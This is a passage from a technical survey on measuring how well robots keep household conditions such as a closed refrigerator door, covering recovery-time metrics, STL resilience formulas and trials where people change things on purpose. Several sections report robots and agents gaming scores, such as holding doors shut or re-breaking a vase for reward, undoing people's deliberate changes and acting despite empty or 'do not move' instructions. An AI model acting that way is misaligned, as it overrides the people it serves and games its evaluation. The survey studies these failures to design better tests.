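Control engineers usually add up the size of the error over time. If e(t) is the difference between the measured value and the desired one, the integral of |e(t)| is the total error, and the integral of e(t)² gives large errors more weight. A refrigerator that is 1°C too warm for ten hours and one that is 10°C too warm for one hour both have a total error of 10 degree-hours, but their squared-error scores are 10 and 100. The integral of t·|e(t)| gives late errors more weight, so an error at the start adds less to the score than a later one of the same size and length.

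The satisfaction fraction s is the crudest of these measures. If the error e is 0 when the condition holds and 1 when it doesn't, the average error is 1 − s. For the refrigerator, measuring error in degrees would better reflect what people care about. The temperature would hardly change if the door were open for one second but would change a lot if it were open for six hours, so there would be less need to invent penalty weights. Most household conditions, such as a clear counter, have no obvious physical quantity to measure.

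The Control Suite contains one task in this tradition, in which a policy steadies a row of connected masses. The score depends on the squares of their positions and of the control forces. Unlike the suite's other tasks, this one ends once the masses are almost at rest in the right place. Tassa and colleagues justify this by noting that a stabilised row is mathematically guaranteed to keep getting closer to its target, though there is no such guarantee for the state of a refrigerator in a busy kitchen.

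### Counting the robot's work instead of the state of the room

Research on robots that run for days or weeks also uses time-based scores, but these mostly measure the robot's activity. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) uses two such measures for mobile robots that worked in an office and a care home for the elderly. Total system lifetime is how long the robot runs before it fails unrecoverably or an expert has to step in without the robot asking for help. Autonomy percentage is the share of the robot's permitted working time that it spends on tasks.

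They added the second measure, autonomy percentage, because a robot can easily have a long lifetime if it does nothing, which is also the reason for a passive baseline. Of the four deployments, a security robot had the longest lifetime, 28 days, with an autonomy percentage of 51.1%. The other three ranged from 18.3% to 53.5%. *Sobi* (2021), a study of a service robot, uses the same measures and reports an autonomy percentage of 69% over an eight-hour working day, with four interventions during the evaluation.

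Hawes and colleagues state that neither measure covers the quality of the service. One of the security robot's jobs was to check whether fire exits had been left open. Driving to an exit and checking it raises the autonomy percentage whether the exit is open or closed. The percentage could therefore be high in a building where every exit stands open all month, or low in one where the exits stay closed and the robot has little to do. The satisfaction fraction is more useful to someone who wants the exits closed, and measuring it requires a sensor on each door rather than a log of the robot's tasks.

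Tests of recent learned policies have the same focus. *Habilis-β* (2026), which introduces a vision-language-action model for long periods of work, has robots repeat a task for an hour. It reports tasks completed per hour and the mean time between interventions, which is the length of the run divided by the number of times the robot needed outside help. In a logistics task with a real humanoid robot, the new policy completed 124 tasks in an hour and averaged 137.4 seconds between interventions, while π0.5 completed 19 and averaged 46.1 seconds. People therefore had to help the new policy about 26 times in the hour and π0.5 about 78 times.

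These figures are much more informative than a success rate from separate short trials, which misses small errors that can build up from one repetition to the next. But they aren't enough to calculate availability, because the mean time between interventions doesn't include how long each interruption lasted. The figures also don't show whether each finished task stayed done while the robot worked on the next.

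The longest recent runs are public demonstrations by robot makers. In May 2026, Figure streamed a test in which its humanoid robots placed packages on a conveyor belt with the label facing down. *Figure AI's Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* (Ticong, 2026) describes a run planned for eight hours that was still going after 17. When techAU published *Figure's fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*, the robots had averaged about 1,250 packages an hour, with occasional poor grips and dropped bags. Several robots took turns, and the company says one can replace another that needs maintenance (Fox News, *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*). The 64 hours are therefore the workstation's running time, and no single robot worked for that long.

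The belt carried each package back to the chute it had come from, so the test undid every placement within one trip around the loop. This is a sensible way to test endurance without needing many packages, but it provides no evidence about whether a finished result lasts, because no placement was supposed to last.

Agibot, a Chinese robot maker, has made stronger claims about a working factory. Business Today's *17,625 tablets inspected in less than 3 days* reports the company's claim that eight robots performed 64,828 tasks over more than 64 hours with a success rate of 99.99%, which would mean only six or seven failed tasks. The article describes the work as continuous but also mentions a six-day livestream, so it is unclear how the hours were spread. The success rate is a share of tasks, so it would be the same even if the robots had stood idle for hours between them.

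Agibot's next test came closer to maintaining a condition. On 2 and 3 November 2026, six of its robots worked for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks, though it isn't known whether they stopped to charge or had human help. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026) lists 277 of those tasks as shelf inspections and restocking jobs, or about one every five minutes.

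Yet the robot responsible for the shelves failed its assessment because customers emptied them faster than it could refill them. Restocking elsewhere in the store didn't help customers who wanted something from an empty shelf. To score the shelves themselves, the evaluator would record when each product ran out and when it was back, then calculate the share of the 24 hours it was in stock. The passive baseline would be the same figure for a store that opened with full shelves and nobody to refill them.

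## Measuring how fast and how durably a robot recovers

The share of time that a door is closed depends on both how often it comes open and how long it stays open each time. To find out what slows a robot down, the evaluator has to time each opening separately. Recovery latency is the time from when the goal condition breaks until it holds again. The three latencies in the refrigerator record are 45, 15 and 10 seconds, but they don't show what the robot was doing during that time or whether each repair lasted.

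### Noticing, deciding and repairing

Recovery latency is easier to interpret when it is split into the time until the robot notices the change, the time from then until it starts to act, and the time the repair takes. A robot that takes 45 seconds to close a door, for example, may have spent most of that time facing away from it. *Bracing for Impact* (2025), a study of humanoid robots that steady themselves with their arms, describes the same sequence after a push. The robot has to detect that its current control method won't keep it upright, compute a new one and execute it, typically in less than half a second.

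The goal signal gives the start and end of the recovery period. The robot has to supply the two times in between. If it has a separate planner, the software can log when the planner marked the requirement as unmet and when it issued the first repair command.

A robot can't notice a change before its next camera image. The cube-stacking policies described earlier took new observations every eight control steps, so a change could go unseen for up to 0.4 seconds. In a home, it matters much more whether the door is in view. If a robot looks into the kitchen once a minute, it takes 30 seconds on average to see a door that someone opened at a random moment. Evaluators should also log when the change first appears in a camera image. If the software flags the open door after 25 seconds, the robot has a perception problem if the door was in view after 5 seconds, but needs to look more often if the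 door only came into view at 25.

A VLA usually doesn't log when it notices a disturbance, so the evaluator can compare the paired runs described earlier, with and without the disturbance, and find when the arm's movements start to differ by more than they do between two undisturbed runs. The time from the disturbance to that point includes both noticing and deciding, which the arm's movements alone can't separate.

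If a simulator pauses while the policy computes, a model that needs 20 seconds to choose an action appears to respond at once. The evaluator should keep the simulation running during the computation, because a door can swing further open in that time.

*Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (McCrory, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a push test of a humanoid that braces its hand against a wall when it is about to lose its balance. Choosing where to put the hand took 388 milliseconds with numerical optimisation and 9.7 with neural networks. With the networks, the robot was stable again an average of 316 milliseconds after detecting a push while walking, which is before numerical optimisation would have finished choosing a hand position.

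The last part, the repair, runs from the first repair command until the condition holds, including any failed attempts. In the earlier example, the arm needed at least 12 seconds to reach the refrigerator door and push it shut. If the same minimum applies here, noticing and deciding took at most 3 seconds of the 15-second recovery but could have taken up to 33 seconds of the 45-second one, and a faster arm wouldn't shorten that time.

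### How long a repair must last

After the second disturbance, at 400 seconds, the door closed at 415, drifted open at 430 and closed again at 440. Measured to the first closing, the recovery took 15 seconds. If the door must stay closed for 30 seconds to count as recovered, the recovery took 40 seconds, because only the closing at 440 lasted that long. The evaluator can't confirm this until 470, but the recovery time is still measured to 440 because including the confirmation period would add the same 30 seconds to every robot's time.

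Without a minimum hold, a robot whose door bounces straight open again could get the best recovery time. The hold should be longer than the condition usually takes to fail, which was 15 seconds for this door. Runs in which the robot stays still after closing the door would show how typical 15 seconds is.

A reading that hovers around the threshold causes a similar problem, since every small wobble counts as a new break and a new recovery. McCrory and colleagues' controller uses two thresholds. When the robot is walking, it starts planning a brace once its balance error reaches 4.5 cm, but the controller treats the robot as stable enough to let go only once the error falls to 2.5 cm. An evaluator could likewise count a door as open beyond 5 degrees and as closed again only below 2 degrees.

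Their results also suggest how a hold requirement could change a comparison. In the walking test of 12 pushes, the robot became stable after 316 milliseconds when it braced and 384 milliseconds when it used only its legs, a difference of 18%. But after the hand let go, the average error stayed around 3 cm, above the 2.5 cm threshold, until about 750 milliseconds after the push. If the error had to stay below the threshold, the advantage of bracing might disappear.

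### The requirement as a formula

Chen, Lin and colleagues combine a deadline for recovery with a minimum time that the recovered condition must hold in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022). They use Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Mensah and Kress-Gazit also used STL for their one-second check after success.

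STL takes "always", "eventually" and "until" from the linear temporal logic described earlier, writes them G, F and U, and adds the time interval in which each applies. The sign ¬ means "not". For a goal condition φ, a recovery deadline α and a minimum hold β, the requirement is:

¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ.

In words, φ stays false until some moment within α seconds, and from that moment it holds for β seconds. Chen and colleagues call the first part recoverability and the second durability. They score both by how much time there was to spare:

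(α − recovery time, hold time − β).

Recovery time here means the time to the first return, and hold time is how long the condition then lasts. A negative number is the amount by which the robot missed that limit. With α = 60 seconds and β = 30 seconds, the refrigerator record gives these results, including the drift as a third break:

| Door opens at | Closes after | Then stays closed for | Pair (s) | Passes? |
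| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 s, by the evaluator | 45 s | 155 s | (15, 125) | yes |
| 400 s, by the evaluator | 15 s | 15 s | (45, −15) | no |
| 430 s, by drifting | 10 s | at least 160 s | (50, at least 130) | yes |

The second recovery was three times as fast as the first but fails because the door didn't stay closed.

The evaluator should apply the formula at the moments when the condition breaks. Chen and colleagues also applied it at every moment of a simulated drone flight, with both limits set to 4 seconds. The drone never broke its height limit of 120 metres, yet its worst pair was (4, −4). That pair came from the last moment of the recording, when the drone had no flight time left to hold the condition.

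### First recovery or any lasting recovery

A weaker formula, which Chen and colleagues call stability, accepts any lasting recovery before the deadline:

F[0,α] G[0,β) φ.

The second disturbance passes this version because the door closed for good at 440 seconds, before the deadline at 460. It doesn't matter that the door had closed and reopened earlier. The stricter formula rules out the closing at 440 because the door was not open for the whole time from 400 to 440.

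Chen and colleagues prefer the stricter version because they want one pair of numbers for each break. If several recoveries can satisfy the formula, it isn't clear which one to measure. A household test can avoid this ambiguity by using the first return that lasts at least β seconds. For the second disturbance, that gives a recovery time of 40 seconds and a pair of (20, at least 130).

For a refrigerator, the stability formula is the better test. The owner wants the door shut within a minute and to stay shut, and a failed first attempt does little harm if the robot corrects it in time. The stricter formula would also fail a robot whose door touched the frame, bounced for a tenth of a second and then closed properly. But a gate that keeps a toddler off the stairs needs the stricter formula, because somebody may walk away once the gate looks closed.

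The pair for the first return is worth reporting even for the refrigerator, because a robot that often needs two attempts may be pushing too gently to latch the door, and the stability formula alone wouldn't show this. An evaluator using that formula should also count passes per disturbance. Otherwise the closing at 440 seconds counts as two successes, one for the break at 400 and one for the drift at 430.

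### Why the two numbers stay apart

Chen and colleagues keep the numbers for recovery speed and hold duration separate because any way of combining them assumes how many seconds of holding make up for a second of delay. Adding them would be simpler, but a long hold could then offset a missed deadline.

They still rank some pairs. A pair that meets both limits beats one that misses either, so (1, 1) beats (−2, 3). If two pairs miss the same number of limits, one beats the other only if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on at least one. Neither (2, 5) nor (3, 3) beats the other, because the first holds longer and the second recovers faster. By these rules, the first refrigerator recovery, (15, 125), beats the second, (45, −15).

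Recovering quickly and staying recovered can conflict. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that has left its lane. If the car steers back sharply, it returns quickly but may overshoot and leave again, whereas if it steers gently, it takes longer but then stays in the lane. The paper's controller computes the best available compromises, and a separate rule then chooses between them. That rule could favour a fast return on one road and staying in the lane longer on another.

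Another reason not to add the numbers is that the evaluator partly determines the hold time. Chen and colleagues also simulated a flock of 30 moving agents and displaced 20 of them at random during three 50-second periods. In one of their worst results, timed from 130.2 seconds, the flock took 72.7 seconds to come back together and then stayed together for 47.2 seconds, until 250.1 seconds. The next displacements began at 250 seconds, so the 47.2 seconds probably reflects the schedule more than the flock's ability to stay together.

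The 155-second hold in the refrigerator record is similar, because the evaluator ended it by opening the door. Only the 15-second hold ended without interference.

### How large a disturbance the robot can handle

*Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani, 2024) instead defines "resilience" as the largest disturbance under which a system still meets its requirement. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) extends this definition to STL and to systems that change continuously, such as the temperature of a building.

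This kind of resilience can be combined with recovery time. A tester could require the door to close within 60 seconds and stay closed for 30, then report the largest disturbance after which the robot still meets this requirement. Saoud et al. and Das et al. calculate the limit from equations for how the system behaves, but nobody has such equations for a VLA in a kitchen. The tester would have to find the limit by experiment, for example by moving a mug further from its plate in each set of runs.

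Some tests of legged robots already measure the largest push a robot can survive. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports this limit for a two-legged robot pushed from each direction, based on more than 300 pushes. McCrory and colleagues searched for the limit in simulation, where their standing robot withstood a push of 15.6 newton-seconds without using its hands and 29.4 with their planner. Neither result includes how long the robot took to recover from the largest push it survived.

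*Resilience in labeled real-time automata* (2026) gives a third definition, in which a system has recovered from a fault once everything it can do from then on is something it could also have done without the fault. A closed door with a damaged hinge would meet the goal condition but fail this test if the damage lets it drift open. The pair from Chen and colleagues would reveal the damage only if the door drifted open during the recording.

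### Runs that never recover

In some runs the robot never restores the condition, so there is no recovery time to average. Suppose policy A closes the door in all 20 of its runs and takes 40 seconds each time, while policy B closes it in 8 of 20 runs and takes 10 seconds each time. Averaging over the successful runs makes B look four times as fast as A, but it excludes the 12 runs in which B left the door open.

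One remedy is a capped mean, which counts any run without a recovery in the first 120 seconds as 120 seconds. Policy A still averages 40 seconds, while B averages (8 × 10 + 12 × 120)/20 = 76 seconds. The capped mean is the average time the door stays open during the first two minutes, provided each repair lasts.

The cap can decide which policy looks better. With a cap of 60 seconds, policies A and B both average 40 seconds. A shorter cap favors B, and a longer one favors A. The evaluator should choose the cap before the test, based on how long the door can safely stay open.

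Statisticians call a time censored when they know only that it is longer than some value. If a door is still open after 120 seconds, its recovery time is censored at "more than 120 seconds". Hold times can be censored too, like the last one in the refrigerator record, which is at least 160 seconds.

When a run never recovers, Chen and colleagues count the time left in the recording as its recovery time. If a door opens at 400 seconds and stays open, the recovery time is 200 seconds in a 600-second recording but 100 seconds in a 500-second one. With a 60-second deadline, the first number of the pair is −140 in the first case and −40 in the second, although the robot did equally badly in both. For such runs, the evaluator should report "not recovered" and how long the recording continued.

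A survival curve shows the share of runs in which the condition is still broken at each moment after the disturbance, so evaluators don't have to choose a single cap. Policy A's curve stays at 100% for 40 seconds and then drops to zero. Policy B's curve drops to 60% at 10 seconds and stays there. The curves cross at 40 seconds. Before then, B is more likely to have closed the door, and afterwards A is. The area under each curve up to 120 seconds is the capped mean, which is 40 seconds for A and 76 for B.

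Survival curves can also include runs that stop early for reasons unrelated to the robot's performance. Suppose that in 10 runs, four robots close the door at 20 seconds, two recordings fail at 30 seconds, two more robots close the door at 50 seconds and two never do. At 20 seconds, the share of doors still open falls to 60%. Half of the four runs still being recorded at 50 seconds recover at that point, which halves the share to 30%. This method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives a recovery rate of 70% by 50 seconds. Leaving out the two failed recordings would give 75%, and counting them as robots that never recovered would give 60%.

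The estimate is fair only if the interrupted runs would have gone about as well as the others. Runs interrupted by a lost camera connection probably meet this condition. But if a robot shuts down after hitting the door too hard, treating its run as interrupted would remove a failure from the estimate. Likewise, if a robot declares the task finished and stops responding while the door is open, its run should stay in the count until the deadline.

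### Recovery times from falls and pushes

Recovery times are easier to find for legged robots than for household tasks. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to walk, run and get up after a fall. In simulation, they compared it with HoST, an earlier method for standing up, and with a controller trained on one recorded get-up motion. All three started from the same 1,000 fallen positions. To succeed, the robot had to be upright within 5 seconds and stay upright for another half-second.

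The success rates include all runs, but the average times include only successful runs. The table's last column adds a capped mean, which counts each failure as 5 seconds.

| Controller and starting positions | Success rate | Mean time, successful runs | Mean time, capped at 5 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HoST, varied falls | 99.9% | 1.57 s | 1.57 s |
| ReLoco, varied falls | 98.3% | 2.02 s | 2.07 s |
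| One recorded motion, varied falls | 49.7% | 2.93 s | 3.97 s |
| One recorded motion, its usual starting pose | 100% | 3.84 s | 3.84 s |

The controller trained on one motion appears to recover almost a second faster from varied falls than from its usual starting pose, even though it fails half the time. The average leaves out the failed runs, and some of the remaining falls may have left the robot partway through the motion it had learned. With the cap, this controller is slightly slower from varied falls than from its usual pose. The cap doesn't change the order of the three controllers, but it roughly doubles the gap between the slowest and ReLoco.

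Fu and colleagues also kicked a real, standing humanoid 47 times. It stayed up five times, fell and got up 34 times, and triggered its hardware protection eight times. They report that it recovered from every fall after which the policy kept running. If the eight protective stops count as failures, the recovery rate is 34 of 42, or 81%. Those stops probably came from some of the hardest impacts, so leaving them out may make the policy look better than it is.

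They timed 30 of the recoveries, ten each from lying face down, face up and on one side. Getting up from the ground took 2.64 seconds on average. The fall took 0.96 seconds, so the average from kick to standing was 3.6 seconds. When timing starts also affects comparisons between positions. Getting up was about a second faster from face up than from face down, but the difference was less than 0.4 seconds when timed from the kick, because the robot took longer to fall onto its back.

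Other push tests set a deadline but score only success or failure. In *RecoverFormer* (2026), a simulated humanoid must return to stable standing within 10 seconds of a push, with 200 runs at each push strength. It recovered every time from pushes of up to 100 newtons and more than 68% of the time from pushes of 250 to 300 newtons. Its body usually stopped swaying within 1.5 seconds, but a robot that took six times as long would also have passed.

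*Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests robots on 5-second walks, with a push at a random moment between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds into the walk. A robot succeeds if it doesn't fall before the walk ends, so it has to stay up for between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds after the push, depending on when the push comes.

Fewer studies measure the hold time. *DeepLTL* (2024) reports the average number of steps that simulated agents stay in a coloured zone they must enter and remain in. For the new method, the paper counts steps from when the agent commits to staying. The comparison method has no such signal, so the paper counts its steps from when the agent first enters the zone. This could favour the new method if its agent moves well inside the zone before committing.

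The closest household example is a drawer-closing test in *STeP* (2026), which describes a system that plans robot movements from STL requirements. If the first attempt fails, the system can make a new plan up to three times. The results show how many of the 20 trials, including those that never succeed, have succeeded after each number of new plans. This gives an upside-down survival curve, measured in attempts instead of seconds. The test only covers recovery from the robot's own failed attempts, so the curve doesn't show how quickly the robot would respond if someone opened the drawer after it had finished.

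## When restoring the condition is the wrong response

All of the scores so far count an open refrigerator door as a failure. If someone has opened it to take out the milk, a robot that shuts it after 10 seconds gets in the way, yet it gets a shorter recovery latency and a higher satisfaction fraction than a robot that waits. A test of maintenance therefore needs trials in which the right response is to leave the condition broken.

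### When a person opens the door

In a deliberate-change trial, a person breaks the goal condition on purpose, and the robot should leave the change alone. The wrong-restoration rate is the share of these trials in which the robot restores the condition before the person has finished. For example, someone might open the refrigerator door and spend 30 seconds putting away shopping. In the matching trial, a motor opens the door to the same angle with nobody nearby, and the robot should close it.

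An evaluator who counts only completed closings would miss a robot that pushes at the door while the person holds it open. Jang and colleagues sort their runs into four outcomes that would also work here: the robot completes a task, touches something without completing a task, moves its arm at least 5 cm without touching anything, or stays put. The evaluator should also measure the delay the robot causes by timing the person with the robot running and again with it switched off.

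A robot that never moves passes every trial in which the right response is to do nothing, so in some trials the person should walk away and forget to close the door. The robot then has to leave the door alone at first and close it later. In other trials, someone carrying a tray could bump the door open by accident and stay in the kitchen. The robot should close the door while the person is still there, so a robot that freezes whenever it sees a person would fail.

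The instruction has to make the right response clear. Taken literally, "keep the refrigerator door closed until I come back" requires the robot to shut the door even while a housemate is using the refrigerator. "Keep it closed when nobody is using it" lets the robot wait until the housemate has finished.

### Two robots with the same score

The numbers in this example are invented. Robots A and B both close the door in all 20 trials with nobody there, and both have an average satisfaction fraction of 0.90. The evaluator then adds 20 trials in which a person opens the door, needs it open for 30 seconds, then shuts it and leaves. Each recording starts when the person opens the door and lasts 120 seconds.

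In 18 of these trials, robot A pushes the door shut every 6 seconds, and the person needs 5 seconds to reopen it. After four interruptions, the person has lost 20 seconds. Robot B does the same in only one trial.

| Invented results | Robot A | Robot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction fraction, nobody at the door | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Satisfaction fraction, person at the door | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wrong-restoration rate | 90% | 5% |
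| Average delay to the person | 18 s | 1 s |

The satisfaction fraction doesn't distinguish the robots even in the new trials, because the person needs the door open for 30 seconds whichever robot is present. If the person gave up after robot A's first push, the door would be open for only 6 seconds and robot A would score 0.95. Subtracting the passive baseline doesn't fix this, since the robot still gets credit for reducing the time the door is open, whoever opened it.

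Twenty trials are enough to show a gap this large, because the 95% Wilson intervals are about 70% to 97% for robot A and 1% to 24% for robot B. Showing that robot B interferes less than one time in ten would take more trials.

### When the instruction no longer applies

Suppose the robot has to keep the door closed until six o'clock. The evaluator can open it at 5:50 in one run and at 6:10 in another, keeping everything else the same. The robot should close it only in the first run. The evaluator can also test a replaced instruction by having a person say "leave it open, I'm defrosting it" and then open the door. The evaluator records how often the robot still closes it and how long after the new instruction the robot last tries to.

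*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for whether people can keep robots within authorised limits. It proposes a related measure, human override latency, which covers how quickly a system accepts a person's intervention and acts on it.

Current policies may do badly when the instruction changes partway through a task. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, two VLAs given a new instruction midway almost never met the new goal at the end. Instructions seem to have more effect at the start of an episode. When Jang and colleagues began episodes with the instruction for a different task in the same scene, two policies completed that task in 92% and 96% of runs. The two studies used different policies and tasks, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

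### When the repair does harm

Sometimes the robot should restore the condition only after an obstruction is cleared, such as a child's hand in the door gap or a bottle sticking out of the refrigerator. To test this, the evaluator can put a dummy hand with a force sensor in the gap, or leave a bottle in the door's path, and compare the repair with one where nothing is in the way. The evaluator measures the peak force and counts collisions and breakages from the disturbance to the end of the repair. A robot can complete a task while applying high forces, as Mensah and Kress-Gazit found when robots pressed a stove button.

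Qin and colleagues also propose counting unsafe recovery attempts and rule violations that the recovery causes. Counting attempts is useful because a door that narrowly misses a hand produces no force reading.

A recovery deadline can make this problem worse, because a robot with 5 seconds left scores better by pushing than by waiting. The evaluator should pause the recovery timer while the hand is in the gap and exclude that time from the satisfaction fraction.

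### Holding the door shut all day

A robot can keep its score high by leaning on the refrigerator door, parking in front of it or never leaving the kitchen. The evaluator can detect the first two methods by having a person try to open the door and recording the delay and how hard the person has to pull. To detect the third, the evaluator can give the robot jobs in other rooms and compare how many it finishes with and without the instruction about the door.

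Patel and Chernova (2026) combine these costs in *Robots That Take Initiative* by comparing what happens with the robot to what would have happened without it. They score the robot as ΔV − ΔC, where ΔV is the change in the value of everything that gets done and ΔC is the change in the cost of doing it. If a person has to undo or redo something because of the robot, ΔC goes up.

One study tested robots with a simulated person, driven by a language model, who adapts to what the robot does. Earlier methods that had looked good on fixed records of human behaviour did much worse in this test, and in some cases added more work than they saved. A refrigerator test with a fixed script would also miss this kind of adaptation, since a real person might start propping the door open with a chair. Any combined score depends on someone's judgment of what a finished job or a lost minute is worth, so the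 evaluator should also report the separate measures.

### Policies that act when they shouldn't

Jang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on current policies. All six policies they tested started moving when the instruction was empty. They used the same starting scenes and random seeds for each type of instruction, so any difference in behaviour comes from the words. Two of the policies also received impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese". Both started moving in all 400 runs, and one completed some task in 61% of its runs and the other in 73%.

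Telling the policies not to act didn't work either. With "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction, none of the six policies held still when there was no real task, and three completed more unrequested tasks than before. Adding the sentence to an ordinary instruction cut the success rate of a fourth policy, SmolVLA, from 75.5% to 1.0%. So adding "unless someone is using it" to a household instruction may do nothing, or may stop the robot from carrying out the rest of the instruction.

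A separate check did better. It compares the actions the policy predicts for the given instruction with those it predicts for an empty one, and holds the arm still if they are nearly the same. This worked for five of the six policies, wrongly stopping at most 5% of ordinary tasks, but for π0.5 it wrongly stopped 22%. The check also runs only once, at the start of an episode. If a person opens the refrigerator five minutes later, neither the check nor the policy tests again whether the robot should act.

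The episodes all took place in one simulated kitchen with no people in it. They tested whether a robot would start moving without a valid task, not how often it would undo something a person had just done. Still, a policy that starts moving regardless of the instruction seems unlikely to leave a door open when someone is using it.

Other systems choose explicitly between acting and waiting. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that watches a table while a person works. When the person finishes an action, a general-purpose AI model compares images from before and after and chooses whether to pick something up, place it or wait. The model's prompt describes waiting as correct if more than one next move is plausible.

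The software cuts the model's reasoning short once the same object has come up three times in a row as the one to move. After that, the model can't choose to wait. The three main tasks (120 trials in total) always had a helpful next move, so they couldn't show whether the robot waits when it should.

### What a person's intervention tells the robot

A robot could treat the opened door as evidence of what the person wants. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with a robot arm that carried a cup incorrectly, for example by tilting it or moving it over a laptop. Ten people pushed the arm to correct it. One version yielded to the push and then returned to its original plan, like a robot that closes the refrigerator as soon as the person lets go. The other version used the push to update its estimate of the person's goal and replanned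 the rest of the movement.

People pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time than the other robot, and it did the task better. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but did not find it more predictable. The experiment favoured learning, because the robot always began with the wrong goal and every participant had been told to correct it.

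A kitchen robot could read too much into an intervention. Someone who opens the refrigerator to get milk doesn't want it open for the rest of the day. Losey and colleagues found a similar problem in simulation, where a person trying to lower a cup also accidentally pulled it towards themselves. A robot that learned from every part of the correction needed correcting for 5.2 time steps on average, compared with 3.6 for one that learned only from the largest change. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) notes earlier work arguing that a correction can mislead a robot if the person's real reason isn't among those it considers. For example, a robot that can infer only that someone wants the refrigerator "open" or "closed" would have trouble representing that they are defrosting it until tonight.

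### Agents that keep things as they were

Research on side effects has examined the opposite approach, in which an agent tries to preserve its surroundings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses penalising an agent for changing its environment, so that it does its job without, say, knocking over furniture. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues showed how this can go wrong in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). In a small simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it removes the sushi from the belt.

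Eating the sushi can't be undone, so it counts as a lasting departure from the starting state. With two of the three types of penalty tested, agents that were penalized for departing from the starting state took the sushi away before the person could eat it. When the penalty instead compared the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, the agents left the sushi alone almost every time. The person eats it in that case too, so the agents had no reason to stop them. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses a later version of the test in which the agent has to take a longer route to interfere, so it is less likely to interfere by chance.

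A persistence score has the same fault as the starting-state penalty, because it compares the door with a fixed state no matter who moved it. Comparing with a robot that does nothing would fix that, but the robot would then have no reason to close a door that had drifted open. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) raises this objection to using inaction as the standard. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, some agents collected a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt and then put it back to break, because it would have broken without them. The evaluator therefore has to decide which changes the robot should reverse, because neither standard determines this.

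### Do these trials belong in every test?

There is a reasonable case for scoring restoration alone. A motor can open a door to the same angle a hundred times, and another laboratory can repeat the test exactly. People act less consistently, and two evaluators may disagree about whether a change was deliberate. If a test scores both restoration and the judgment of when to restore, a low score could mean that the robot did either one poorly. Sometimes a robot is also supposed to resist outside forces. *CHIP* (2025), a study of humanoid control, describes research that trains robots to keep following a planned motion under strong forces, such as when pulling heavy carts.

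The opposing argument is that developers train robots to do well on tests, so a test that rewards only restoration will produce robots that resist people. The evidence for this comes from research on controlling a robot's body, not from household tasks. *SoftMimic* (Margolis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding a robot for following a fixed motion while random forces push it encourages the robot to be as stiff as possible. In simulation, the paper's stiff comparison controller resisted with about 550 newtons per metre, so moving the robot's hand by 10 cm would take about 55 newtons.

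In *CompliantBot*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such training. They trained three versions of a humanoid controller, with two training runs each, and tested every policy in 224 simulated scenarios. In the main test, a steady force of 5 or 10 newtons pulled on part of the robot's body for three seconds while it followed a planned motion.

| Training | Movement with the pull | Extra error after release |
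| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 9.96 cm | 0.58 mm |
| With pulls, same task reward | 6.80 cm | 0.24 mm |
| With pulls and a reward for yielding | 18.75 cm | 0.19 mm |

Training with pulls but no reward for yielding made the robot harder to move and more accurate at returning to its task. An evaluator who measured only recovery would have called this an improvement. The third version yielded most and recovered best, so a robot doesn't have to resist people to recover well. Steady pulls had the same effect on yielding when the robots were walking. With a spring, however, the robot trained on pulls moved farther than the standard one but experienced more force, so whether it resists more depends on whether resistance is measured by distance or force.

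These results make the worry plausible, but they don't show that a benchmark has this effect. None of these experiments trained a robot to maintain a household condition and then counted how often it undid a person's change. A direct test would train one copy of a policy only on doors that open with nobody there and another copy on both those and doors that people open on purpose, then compare how often each closes a door that someone meant to leave open.

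The concern about repeatability is a good reason to keep the restoration trials unchanged and add the deliberate-change trials. A mannequin with its hand on the door could make the new trials more repeatable, though less realistic. The two results should stay separate, since averaging them would let a robot offset a poor result for shutting the door on people by closing it faster when nobody is there.

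## What a household benchmark would need

None of the benchmarks described so far has both restoration trials and deliberate-change trials, though existing simulators contain many of the parts needed to build one that does. Building it would require changes to when the simulator stops, how it checks the goal, what can happen in the scene, and what the policy can do while it waits. On a real robot, the evaluator would also need a way to track the goal condition throughout the test.

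### Running on and checking again

The easiest change is to keep the simulator running after success. ManiSkill already has a setting for this, and long episodes are normal in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition on 50 of BEHAVIOR-1K's activities. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry. Human demonstrations last 6.6 minutes on average, and the robot gets twice the average human time for each activity, so its time limit averages about 13 minutes. Adding ten minutes after success would less than double that limit.

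Long runs expose faults in the software. Larchenko and colleagues couldn't run many copies of the simulator on one machine, partly because of a memory leak, and they had to rerun episodes that crashed. Evaluators should rerun a crashed episode from the same starting scene and publish the number of crashes, which may be higher for robots that push hard against things.

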